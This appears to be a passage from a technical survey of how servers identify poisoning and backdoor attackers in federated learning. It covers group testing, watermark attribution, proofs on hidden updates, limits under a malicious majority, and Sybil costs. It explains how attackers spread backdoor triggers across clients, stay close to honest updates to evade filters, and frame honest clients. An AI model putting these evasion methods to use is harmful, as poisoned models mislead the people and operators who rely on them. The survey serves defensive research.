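| Row 3 | client 7 | client 8 | client 9 |

Suppose the server can always tell whether a sum contains a poisoned update. If client 5 is the only attacker, the sums for row 2 and column 2 test positive, and client 5 is the only client in both.

If clients 1 and 5 both attack, rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 test positive, which leaves four suspects: clients 1, 2, 4 and 5. The same results would appear if the attackers were clients 2 and 4, any three of the four, or all of them. If the server accused all four, it would wrongly accuse two of the seven honest clients. Two randomly placed attackers are in different rows and columns half of the time. Otherwise they share a row or a column, and the server identifies both exactly.

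Examining the sums more closely does not fully resolve the ambiguity. The row sums and the column sums have the same total, so any five of the six sums determine the last one. For each parameter, the server therefore has five independent equations in nine unknowns. For example, adding 0.1 to that parameter in the updates of clients 1 and 5 and subtracting 0.1 in those of clients 2 and 4 would leave all six sums unchanged.

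### FedGT: overlapping groups and a decoder

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, turned this idea into a defence for cross-silo learning. In most of their experiments there were 15 clients, up to five of them malicious, and everyone took part in every round. The server ran the group test only once, in the first round for MNIST and in the fifth for CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a collection of skin images. The procedure has four steps:

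1. **Assignment.** The server puts the 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four. A client belongs to about two groups on average.
2. **Testing.** The server measures how well each group's combined model performs on 100 validation examples, and reduces its final layer to one number with principal component analysis. It clusters the groups on these two values with k-means, declares the best-performing cluster clean and treats all other groups as positive.
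3. **Decoding.** From the number of clean groups, the server estimates how many clients are malicious. It then calculates how likely each client is to be honest, given all eight test results $t$:

$$L_i = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{client } i \text{ is honest} \mid t)}{\Pr(\text{client } i \text{ is malicious} \mid t)}$$

4. **Removal.** The server excludes the clients it flags and continues with secure aggregation over the rest.

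The calculation in step 3 assumes that each group test has a 5% chance of being wrong. FedGT has two ways of using the values of $L_i$ to flag clients. The threshold decoder flags every client whose $L_i$ is below a cut-off, which the designers choose by simulation to balance missed attackers against false alarms. The count decoder flags the clients with the lowest $L_i$, up to the number the server estimated in step 3.

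Estimating the number of attackers can be hard even with perfect tests. In the grid, four positive groups are exactly as likely with three randomly placed attackers as with two. If clients 1 and 5 attack, all four suspects have the same $L_i$, so a count decoder set to return two attackers would have to choose arbitrarily among the four.

#### Choosing the groups

FedGT becomes ordinary federated learning when each group contains one client, and ordinary secure aggregation when all 15 clients are in one group. Smaller groups make a poisoned update easier to notice because fewer honest updates dilute it, but they also reveal more about each member.

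The server can add and subtract the sums of overlapping groups, and the result may cover fewer clients than any single group. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that the privacy equals that of secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients that any such combination can isolate. In the 3 by 3 grid, $r$ is 3. Their groups of four keep $r$ at 4 because they assigned clients to groups using an error-correcting code with suitable properties.

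Some groups must also be free of attackers. If every group contains one, the test has no clean sum for comparison but will still label the best cluster clean. The designers accept at most a 20% chance that randomly placed attackers contaminate every group. This allows up to five attackers among the 15 clients, or eight in a larger arrangement of 30 clients in 12 groups of six. The same rule would allow three attackers in the grid of nine, although the grid often cannot identify even two.

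#### Results

The malicious clients relabelled images of 1 as 7 on MNIST, horses as deer on CIFAR-10, and melanomas as harmless moles on ISIC2019. The table gives the attack success rate. The last column shows the rate when the server is given the attackers' identities.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | No defence | Threshold decoder | Count decoder | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
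| MNIST | 5 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.6% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| ISIC2019 | 0 | 25.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | 30.5% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 21.3% |
| ISIC2019 | 5 | 38.7% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

The threshold decoder protected the CIFAR-10 model almost as well as if the attackers had been known. The results include the share of group tests that were wrong (5.4% on MNIST, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on ISIC2019), but not how many clients FedGT wrongly accused or missed.

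In the paper's simulation of FedGT with 15 clients, the threshold decoder misclassifies on average about two clients when three are malicious, about four when four are malicious, and between four and five when five are, using the paper's definition of the error. Flagging nobody would misclassify three, four and five clients respectively. The numbers hardly change if the group tests are wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, so most of the errors come from ambiguous groups, as in the grid.

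Many of the errors are probably false accusations. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, the threshold decoder removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but the model's overall accuracy was 76.5%, lower than the 78.1% with no defence. On ISIC2019, accuracy was 54.9% with the decoder and 60.3% with no defence.

ISIC2019 has the most realistic data, divided among clients partly by the equipment that took the images, and two of the clients were very different from the rest. FedGT reduced the rate of melanomas classified as moles even without an attack, probably by removing honest clients whose data made the model more likely to predict "mole". Xhemrishi and colleagues see this as a benefit to the model, but for attribution, removing an honest client is a false accusation. The test measures whether a group's model does worse on the server's 100 images, so it cannot be used to distinguish a poisoner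 from an honest clinic with unusual data. The two rarest conditions each make up about 1% of the dataset, so the server would have around one image of each for recognising the contribution of a clinic that specialises in them.

FedGT did about as well against an untargeted attack that shifted every label by one. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, the threshold decoder raised accuracy from 49.1% to 76.8%. A form of robust aggregation that also works with secure aggregation reached 78.5% without identifying any attackers.

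None of these attacks used a hidden trigger. A backdoored model would do well on the server's ordinary validation images, so the test might misidentify which cluster is clean. Attackers could also behave honestly in the one round with a group test. Testing in every round would make this harder, but it would require more communication and reveal more sums.

### FedAttr: estimating one client's update from group sums

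*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) estimates each client's update from group sums. It is meant to identify clients who break a licence by using a publisher's documents without permission, rather than poisoners. The documents contain a watermark, a pattern that a model picks up when it trains on them.

The experiments used two kinds of watermark. In the first, a language model reworded the documents, favouring words on a secret list. The publisher detects this watermark by counting those words in the output of the model being tested. The second kind added invented facts about made-up companies, and the publisher detects it by asking the tested model about them.

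#### Subtracting groups with and without the client

To estimate client $i$'s update, the server requests the sums of $M$ random groups that include the client and $M$ that do not. It subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of a group's updates, each $U_m$ contains client $i$ and $N$ others, and each $V_m$ contains $N$ clients other than $i$. Suppose the server is estimating C's update with $M = 1$ and $N = 2$, and the groups are $U_1$ = {C, A, B} and $V_1$ = {A, D}, where D is a fourth client. A's update cancels, leaving an estimate of C's update plus B's minus D's. Over many random groups, the other clients' updates cancel on average.

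If a draw put the same other clients in both sets, the difference would be client $i$'s exact update. The server therefore checks the groups before requesting any sums, and draws again if the difference would have too little of the other clients' updates left in it.

The main experiments used ten clients, with $N = 5$ and $M = 5$. At these settings, the variance of an estimate's error is about as large as the variance between the clients' updates. A single estimate of a client's update is therefore noisy, and FedAttr depends on looking for a known pattern over several rounds.

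#### Scoring relative to the current model

The publisher adds the estimated update to the current global model and runs the watermark detector on the result. It then subtracts the detector's score for the global model alone:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \text{score}(w_t + \hat\Delta_i) - \text{score}(w_t)$$

The subtraction matters because the global model picks up the watermark from the guilty clients in the first few rounds, and every client's model then seems to contain it. Without the subtraction, the detector flagged 57% of the innocent clients under one method of combining updates and 67% to 71% under another, even though it had access to their exact updates.

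#### Combining the rounds

One round gives only weak evidence, so the publisher adds up the scores over $T$ rounds and divides by $\sqrt{T}$, a standard way of combining tests known as Stouffer's method:

$$Z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i^{(t)}$$

The method flags a client if $Z_i$ is at least 4. In one experiment, guilty clients averaged at least 3.3 in every round, which gives a $Z_i$ of at least 7.4 after five rounds. Innocent clients stayed within 1.2 of zero, so one that scored 1.2 every time would reach only 2.7 after five rounds. It would pass 4 after 12 rounds, however, so the paper's error guarantee does not support a fixed threshold for arbitrarily long training. In practice, innocent clients' scores varied in sign, and a test of up to 20 rounds produced no false positives.

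#### Results and costs

Ten clients fine-tuned adapters for a language model with 3 billion parameters, and three of them trained on data that was 20% watermarked. After five rounds, FedAttr had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both watermarks and both methods of combining updates. With three runs of each combination, the false positive rate is based on 84 decisions about innocent clients. If those decisions were independent, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

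FLForensics flagged no clients in these tests because HDBSCAN treated all ten as noise. FLDetector found none of the guilty clients and flagged 14% to 24% of the innocent ones. Neither method was designed for clients who train normally on unlicensed text.

FedAttr also made no errors with 100 clients, or with 20 clients when only half took part in each round. It did worse when the clients' data were very uneven, which makes their updates cancel less well. In one such test, it found 67% of the guilty clients after five rounds and all of them after ten. With even more uneven data, it found 67% of the guilty clients and wrongly flagged 11% of the innocent ones.

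The group sums took 5 minutes and the detector took 27, adding 6.3% to the 8.5 hours of training. These times were measured on a single computing cluster. With pairwise masks, each group sum needs its own masks, so each client would have to upload an average of 55 masked updates per round instead of one.

#### Why the result may not carry over to poisoners

FedAttr assumes that every client follows the protocol and that the publisher knows exactly what to look for. With a backdoor, investigators may not learn the trigger until long after training. If they had saved the estimates, they could then score them on the target input, but honest clients with many examples of the attacker's label might also score highly, as they did in FLForensics.

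An attacker can also send different updates to different groups. Suppose it sends a poisoned update only to groups that include an honest client V, and an honest update to all others. On average, the estimates for V and the attacker would then contain equal amounts of the poison, so V would look just as guilty. Clients could prevent this by committing cryptographically to one update and proving that they used it in every sum.

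### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that a hidden value satisfies a condition without revealing the value. RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, three systems published between 2021 and 2023, use such techniques to check updates under secure aggregation. A typical condition is a limit on the update's length:

$$\lVert g_i \rVert_2 \le B$$

In RoFL and ACORN, each client attaches a proof that its masked update obeys the limit. In EIFFeL, each client splits its update into secret shares, and the other clients help to check it. EIFFeL can also enforce other conditions, as long as they can be written as a public formula that everyone agrees on.

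Client C's update, (−0.40, +0.60), has a length of 0.72, which C can prove is within a limit of 0.8. If C multiplies the update by five, its length becomes 3.61 and C cannot produce a valid proof. The server can then identify C and reject the update without seeing its contents. This is stronger evidence than a statistical flag, because an honest client running correct software shortens its update to fit the limit and always passes. A failed proof shows that the client broke the rule, but the cause may be a software fault rather than the operator's intent.

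Passing the check is weak evidence that an update is harmless. If C is a poisoner, its original update passes, and an attacker can always scale a backdoor down to fit the limit. The scaling attack in the main FLForensics experiments, for example, worked with updates of ordinary size. A lower limit of 0.5 would force C to shorten its update, but it would also force an honest hospital with rare cases to shorten its update.

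The limit caps the damage per round. If 100 clients have equal weights, one of them can move the average by at most $B/100$. Over 1,000 rounds, however, small shifts in the same direction can add up to $10B$ if the honest clients' updates do not counteract them, and each of the malicious updates would have a valid proof.

### Clustering encrypted models

Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, lets the server cluster clients without decrypting their models. The method uses functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one calculation on encrypted data but not the data. For each layer of the network, the server learns how far the client's parameters $W_i$ extend in the direction of the global model's parameters $W$:

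$$V_i = \frac{\langle W_i, W \rangle}{\lVert W \rVert_2}$$

The server therefore has one readable number per layer for every client. It clusters the clients on these numbers with k-means, rejects the cluster whose members are least alike, and obtains a key that decrypts only the combined model of the remaining clients. This is the reverse of FoolsGold and STAR-FL, which treat clients that are too alike as suspicious. Honest clients with varied data could end up in the rejected cluster, and the server always rejects a cluster, even if nobody is attacking.

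Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients, up to half of which were malicious and relabelled one class of images. With half of the clients malicious and very uneven MNIST data, the final model recognised 70% of the images in the attacked class, while models trained with the other methods recognised almost none. SRFed also did best on CIFAR-10, though its performance declined with more attackers when the data were very uneven. These figures measure the model's performance, and the paper gives no false positive or false negative rates for identifying malicious clients.

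A projection records only one direction, which an attacker can exploit. If a layer of the global model is (1.00, 2.00), its projection is 2.24. A client that adds (+0.40, −0.20) gets (1.40, 1.80), whose projection is also 2.24. The update is twice as long as A's, but it doesn't change the server's measurement. A flag from SRFed is evidence that a model was unusual in the directions measured, but a client that passes may still have changed the model in directions that SRFed doesn't measure.

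The encryption also relies on the server following the protocol. A dishonest server could declare 19 of the 20 clients malicious and ask for a combined model that contains only the last client's update. To prevent this, clients would have to check the list and refuse to help decrypt small groups.

### A sharper estimate leaks more

In FedAttr, the number of group sums $M$ controls both accuracy and privacy, so the two can be compared directly. The table is for ten clients and $N = 5$. The false positive rates and scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other columns follow from their formulas, assuming that updates are normally distributed. Leakage is the information that one estimate gives about the client's update, in bits per independent direction in which updates vary.

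| $M$ | Error variance, relative to variance between clients | Average score of innocent clients | False positive rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.71 | 29% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.90 | 0% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.23 |

With two sums of each kind, the estimates are so imprecise that innocent clients could be accused. Increasing $M$ makes the estimate more accurate but also reveals more of the client's update, which an attacker could use to reconstruct the client's data.

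The loss of privacy is much greater than the table shows, because its figures cover only one estimate. Estimating all ten clients gives the server 100 group sums per round, which is 100 equations in ten unknowns for each parameter. The server can almost certainly solve these and recover every update exactly. The publisher receives ten estimates per round and could usually do the same if it knew who was in each group. The 3 by 3 grid avoids this because its sums have rank five, but for the same reason it cannot always distinguish two attackers from two innocent clients.

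Attribution does not always require this much information. A length proof reveals only whether the client complied, and SRFed reveals one number per layer. FedAttr could in principle compute the watermark score under encryption and release only that. Such designs work when the server knows during training what to measure. Tracing a backdoor starts from a target input that somebody finds later, so the server would need to have kept enough information to trace an input it did not yet know.

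One possible compromise is to store the masked updates separately from the means of unmasking them. In the protocol of Marcedone and colleagues, the other clients hold pieces of the secrets behind both of C's masks. If they kept those pieces and the server kept C's masked update, a large enough group of clients could agree to unmask that one update after an incident. A consortium of hospitals might manage this for a year or two, but phones that joined once and left would not be available to supply their pieces.

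## When the adversary controls many clients

An adversary that controls enough clients can hide the evidence against each one, much as secure aggregation does, even if the server reads and stores every update. The server judges clients largely by comparing them with each other, and the adversary controls part of the comparison group. The adversary can also divide an attack among its clients so finely that no single client looks suspicious.

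### An even split leaves the server guessing

Suppose six clients train a model with one parameter. In every round, clients 1 to 3 send updates that raise the parameter, and clients 4 to 6 send updates that lower it by the same amount. Each group's updates are what honest training on some plausible dataset would produce.

| | Clients 1–3 | Clients 4–6 | Server's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | honest | malicious, training on invented data | three raise, three lower |
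| Case 2 | malicious, training on invented data | honest | three raise, three lower |

The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same result in both. If the rule flags clients 4 to 6, it is right in case 1, but in case 2 it flags three honest clients and misses three attackers. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because a rule that flags the right group with a probability of 70% in one case can do so with a probability of at most 30% in the other. A longer log or a better clustering algorithm would not change this.

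The same argument limits what a server can learn once half of its users are malicious. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) considers a group in which half the users report data that favour the value −1 and the other half report data that favour +1. Either half could be the honest one, so to guarantee a result within 0.5 of the honest users' value, the server would have to choose a number within 0.5 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

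Even when less than half of the data is honest, a server can sometimes narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies algorithms that return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. In the six-client example, the list would have two entries, one for clients 1 to 3 and one for clients 4 to 6. This is useful for learning, because someone can test both models, but it doesn't tell an investigator which group is malicious.

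### What can break the tie

The server needs a fact or an assumption that is not in the log. The most common assumption is that most clients are honest. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) calls this necessary for any defence that relies on the majority's behaviour, since a malicious majority would define what the server treats as normal. With four clients raising the parameter and two lowering it, a server that assumes an honest majority would suspect the two. But it cannot confirm the assumption from the log, and an adversary who can register three more clients can reverse the majority.

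A small set of trusted data can also be enough to break the tie. Charikar and colleagues show informally that the number of verified examples needed to choose among $m$ candidate answers grows only with the logarithm of $m$. EnCAgg uses clients known to be honest for the same purpose, which is why it still worked when 60% of clients were malicious. But the trusted data must cover the disputed question. For example, a hundred verified images of common diseases would not settle a dispute about a rare one.

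A confirmed wrong prediction is another kind of outside fact. If raising the parameter makes the model more likely to label a certain car "bird", and a person confirms that it is a car, then clients 1 to 3 pushed the model towards the error, whichever group is larger. FLForensics starts from such an error, and it missed only 2 of 40 attackers when 40% of clients were malicious. The confirmed error is evidence of which clients contributed to the harm, but clients 1 to 3 may have been honest clients with mislabelled images.

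Verifying that six clients are six separate hospitals makes an honest majority more plausible, because an adversary would have to corrupt four hospitals instead of registering four accounts. Verification doesn't show which hospitals are honest.

### Why non-IID data lower the limit

An honest majority is often not enough when clients have different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how far the limit falls. They describe the differences among honest clients with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

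$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal H} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_{\mathcal H} \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal H} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients, $\nabla L_i$ is client $i$'s gradient, and $\nabla L_{\mathcal H}$ is their average gradient. The left side measures how much the honest clients disagree. $G$ allows for disagreement that remains even when their average gradient is zero, and $B$ for disagreement that grows with the average gradient. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

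$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The limit is the usual one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$, and one sixth when $B = 2$.

The proof also relies on two cases that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose there are ten hospitals and a parameter that matters only for a rare disease. Three hospitals send updates that strongly favour a high value, and three send updates that strongly favour a low one. The other four hardly ever see the disease, so their updates only weakly favour the low value. In one case the three that strongly favour the low value are malicious, and in the other the three that favour the high value are. Seven of the ten hospitals are honest either way, but four of those seven provide almost no information about the parameter, so the server can't use the honest majority to work out which group is malicious.

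Allouah and colleagues found a lower limit in an experiment with ten honest clients, each of which held images of only one handwritten digit. They added between one and nine attackers that reversed the signs of their updates, and tested four forms of robust aggregation. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which in this experiment meant four or more attackers.

Even below the limit, the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee grows quickly with the share of malicious clients. It is proportional to $f / (n - (2+B^2)f)$. If $B^2 = 2, which puts the limit at 25%, this factor is 0.17 when 10% of clients are malicious, 1 at 20% and 6 at 24%.

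These results are about learning a good model. Identifying the attackers can be impossible whatever share of the clients they control. Suppose five of 100 clients are attackers who send exactly the updates that five honest specialist clinics would send. They may do little damage to the model, but no rule that uses only the log could distinguish them from real clinics.

### How spreading an attack weakens the evidence

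An adversary with many clients can also give each of them less to do. An illustrative model shows how much this helps. Suppose that inserting a backdoor takes a certain total push towards the wrong label in each round, and that the $k$ malicious clients share it equally. Each client's update also contains random variation in the same direction, independent between clients and rounds, with a standard deviation of one noise unit. If the total push is $P$ noise units per round, then after $T$ rounds a malicious client's average push stands out from zero by

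$$z = \frac{P}{k}\sqrt{T}$$

standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that average. Setting $z$ to 3, a common threshold, gives $T = (3k/P)^2$. The table uses $P = 10$ and rounds up to whole rounds. The last column is for a server that already knows which clients belong to the group and adds up their pushes.

| Malicious clients | Push per client | Rounds to reach 3, each client alone | Rounds to reach 3, whole group pooled |
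|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 225 | 5 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 22,500 | 45 |

With ten times as many clients, detection takes a hundred times as many rounds, because the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 225 rounds, the 50 clients would have an average score of 3, which is the threshold, so about half would still be below it. Only rounds in which a client takes part count, so at 10% participation, 225 appearances take about 2,250 rounds.

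Pooling works because the pushes add up while the noise partly cancels. The 50 clients together push by 10 units, and their combined noise is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, so the group stands out by 1.4 standard errors per round, compared with 0.2 for a single client. Pooling still works if the group includes some honest clients, but it takes longer. If only 25 of the 50 were malicious, the server would need 18 rounds instead of 5.

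Finding the group is the hard part, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 clients from 1,000, too many for the server to test. The server also cannot just pick the 50 clients with the highest scores. Among 1,000 honest clients, the top 50 in a single round would stand out as a group by nearly 15 standard errors by chance alone, compared with 1.4 for the real attackers. The server can instead choose the group on other grounds, such as registration dates or software versions, and only then add up the scores. It can also form groups from one set of rounds and test them on another.

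Unusual data push a client's updates in the same direction every round, unlike the noise in this model. An honest specialist hospital with a steady push of 0.2 towards the attacker's label would also reach three standard errors in the same 225 rounds. More rounds make a small push easier to measure, but they don't show whether it comes from an attack or from unusual data.

### Backdoors divided among clients

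In a distributed backdoor attack, malicious clients divide the trigger among themselves. The best-known version, DBA, cuts a visual trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. Some later attacks give clients overlapping pieces so that the backdoor survives if some clients are never selected. Others coordinate the clients' updates so that each is small but their sum still has the intended effect. According to *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), splitting the trigger makes each client's updates less abnormal but often requires more poisoned data or a longer attack.

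*SoK*, a systematic review by Lian, Zeng and Wang (November 2026), found that none of 19 studies had compared split and full backdoor triggers with the same attackers. Researchers had credited splitting the trigger among clients with making backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect, but they usually compared several clients holding pieces with a single client holding the full trigger, so the number of attackers changed as well.

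They then made that comparison themselves in 875 training runs. In most runs, 100 clients trained image classifiers, the server selected ten per round, and the adversary controlled one or four clients. Some runs had 14 attackers.

| What changed | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| More attackers, all with the full trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 percentage points |
| Same attackers, with pieces instead of the full trigger | −16.5 to +18.5 percentage points |

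Adding attackers helped the attack in every run of every configuration. Splitting the trigger helped or hurt it, depending mainly on where the pieces were. The range for splitting covers only tests that allowed equal tuning of local training for the split and full triggers. On CIFAR-10, with the pieces close together as in DBA, the split backdoor was 9.6 points weaker than the full one after 100 rounds without attacks. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, it was 16.6 points stronger. Lian and colleagues ran the corner tests after seeing their main results, with five repetitions each, so these figures are less certain than the effect of adding attackers.

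Another test separated the effect of the number of clients from that of the number of poisoned updates. A single client that sent four enlarged malicious updates left a backdoor within 6.1 points of the one left by four clients that sent one each. Which client sends the updates hardly changes the adversary's effect on the model, but it matters a great deal for attribution, because a client that sends all four has four times as much evidence against it as a client that sends one.

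Splitting the trigger among clients did not help malicious updates pass the server's filters. On CIFAR-10, FLAME accepted 22% of the malicious updates from clients with the full trigger and 17% from clients with only part of it. FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained by the server on clean data, accepted 64% and 58%, respectively.

Splitting the trigger among clients complicates tracing, because a model trained on the pieces does not learn one combined trigger. In such models, the most effective single piece worked, at the median, 86% as often as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. Someone might therefore report an image that carries only one piece. Influence scores for that image would probably point to the client that trained on that piece, and investigators could wrongly rule out its three partners. Lian and colleagues did not test tracing,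 but they recommend testing defences on single pieces too, which none of the 15 papers they checked had done.

### Attacks that stay close to honest updates

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort backdoors by the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Detection and robust aggregation work best when this distance is large. They argue that when it is small, the backdoor is only weakly embedded, and the server can remove it by briefly training the global model on clean data. If the server uses only one of these approaches, an adversary can still succeed at some range of distances.

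The tests used 20 clients on CIFAR-10 and an adversary that knew the server's method and settings and saw every honest update before sending its own. The table gives the number of malicious clients needed to break each defence, where a defence counts as broken if the attack success rate is above about 50%.

| Defence | Alone | With training on clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 |
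| Krum, which accepts the update closest to its neighbours | 1 | more than 8 |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 |
| Median of means, which takes the median of group averages | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-Metrics, which keeps the 30% of updates with the best distance scores | 4 | more than 8 |

Training on clean data alone failed against a single attacker. The three combinations that withstood eight attackers also did so on non-IID data and on MNIST, though some gave only partial protection. With eight attackers on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still 13.7% for FLAME, 26.9% for Krum and 35.5% for Multi-Metrics. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 75% and 80%, compared with about 85% for an undefended model. The server also needed 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client held.

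The experiments support Fenaux and colleagues' conjecture that a suitable pair of defences can cover every distance. They also show that detection alone can fail with very few attackers if the adversary knows enough. The added training protects the model in the range where detection is weakest, but it does not identify the malicious clients.

### Common behaviour and common ownership

Clustering can correctly identify a group of clients without showing who is behind it. Suppose it finds ten clients whose updates all push the model towards the same wrong label. One person may have created all ten as fake clients, malware may have infected ten phones without their owners' knowledge, or ten owners may have installed the same faulty app, which mislabels their photographs. The updates could be identical in all three cases.

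Many methods treat similar behaviour as a sign of coordination, and FoolsGold relies on this assumption, but clients can behave alike without communicating. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes malware that spreads to many phones and then runs independently on each. The program gives every infected phone the same goal, but the phones exchange no messages and receive no commands from a central computer, so an investigator would find no traffic connecting them. Conversely, one operator can give its Sybil clients different data and make them behave differently.

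Evidence of ownership has to come from outside the updates, for example from payment details, registration records or an examination of the devices. It needs the same care as statistical evidence, because thousands of unrelated phones can share a mobile network's internet address, and one IT contractor may register the computers of several independent clinics.

### Registration costs and device checks

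A server can make Sybil clients more expensive by requiring something hard to duplicate for each identity, such as a contract, a deposit or a physical device. Without such a check, an adversary can cheaply run many simulated phones on one computer. Mouri and colleagues note that client verification is the main obstacle to this attack.

Device attestation is the usual check for phones. The phone's hardware or operating system gives the server evidence that the device is real and the app has not been altered. This makes simulated phones much harder to use, but it does not stop an attacker from buying real ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts the price at about $25 per device. At that price, 0.01% of the clients in a network of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before paying anyone to operate them, while 10% of the clients in a network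 of 1,000 phones would cost $2,500. A fixed cost per device therefore protects a large network much better than a small one.

Attestation has other limits. A phone that runs the genuine app on poisoned photographs passes. Malware on a genuine phone might also pass if it gains enough control to change the update undetected. Attestation also can't show that ten real phones belong to ten different people. To limit each person to one client, the server would have to identify its users, which conflicts with the anonymity that phone systems offer.

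In a consortium, the contract is the main protection against one party controlling many clients. The organisers can look up who owns each member and count subsidiaries of one company as a single participant. But they can't rule out that an intruder has entered several members' systems through a shared supplier.

### Making honest clients look guilty

When a server judges clients by comparing their updates, an adversary can change an honest client's score without tampering with that client. Suppose the server reduces each update to one number and flags any client more than 5 away from the median. Five honest clients have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The median is 3, and the client at 8 is exactly 5 away, so the server flags nobody. Two malicious clients then join with values of 0. The median falls to 2, so the server flags the honest client at 8, even though its update is the same as before,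 and does not flag either attacker.

Fenaux and colleagues used this weakness against Multi-Metrics, which scores each update by its distances from all the others. Their malicious clients both improved their own scores and worsened those of honest clients. They did this to get a backdoor accepted, and they report its success rate but not how many honest clients the server rejected. Multi-Metrics rejects 70% of updates in every round, or 14 of 20 clients, so rejection is very weak evidence that a client is malicious.

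An adversary might also frame a particular client. Pejo and colleagues' attack on a rival's contribution score did this, and an attacker in FedAttr would do the same by poisoning only the groups that contain its victim. An adversary with more malicious clients has more opportunity to do this, because it controls more of the comparison group.

The server can test how much a flag depends on other clients by repeating the comparison without some of them. In the example, the flag disappears if the server leaves out the two clients at 0. A flag that depends on two other clients is weak evidence, although the test doesn't show which client is malicious. This kind of manipulation doesn't affect evidence that involves no comparison, such as a failed proof that an update is within the length limit.

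An adversary can also frame honest clients through their cluster. If investigators treat everyone in a cluster as part of one operation, the adversary has a reason to imitate an honest client closely enough to be grouped with it. Investigators should therefore examine the updates and device of each client in a suspicious cluster rather than judge the cluster as a whole.

### How many clients an adversary can plausibly control

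Experiments on detection commonly make 10% to 40% of clients malicious, and some go further. Estimates for deployed phone networks are much lower.

| Estimate | Malicious share | In a network of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, update poisoning | up to 0.01% | up to 100,000 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | up to 0.1% | up to 1 million |
| Chen and colleagues | 1–10% | 10–100 million |
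| Common in experiments | 10–40% | 100–400 million |

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, based their figures on surveys of the field and discussions with experts. Update poisoning has the lower limit because it needs deeper access to each device. They point out that Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. Such an attacker would have to evade malware scanners for months and keep up with changes to the app, and could probably make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords.

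These are informed judgements, and nobody has measured how many clients of a deployed network are malicious. They also assume that the operator has dealt with Sybil clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if an adversary can run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning. The figure of 0.01% therefore doesn't apply to a network without such checks.

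Chen and colleagues' range of 1% to 10% is newer and less strict, and they tested it with 100 clients, not a billion. They mainly object that earlier experiments guarantee the attackers a place in each round. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random, an adversary would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. With ten malicious clients, at least four would appear in only about 0.8% of rounds.

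Mouri and colleagues agree that an adversary would struggle to coordinate 200,000 devices, or 20% of a network of a million. But they consider compromising a large share of devices more plausible if malware acts independently on each phone, because this needs no coordination. They give the hypothetical example of an attack on a keyboard app, modelled on malware that has infected phones for other purposes. Spreading malware that widely without anyone noticing would still be difficult.

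Even a small share of malicious clients can do harm. In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, update poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on a set of handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4% when the server used plain averaging. With robust aggregation, a simple defence, poisoning by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. These attacks were untargeted, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

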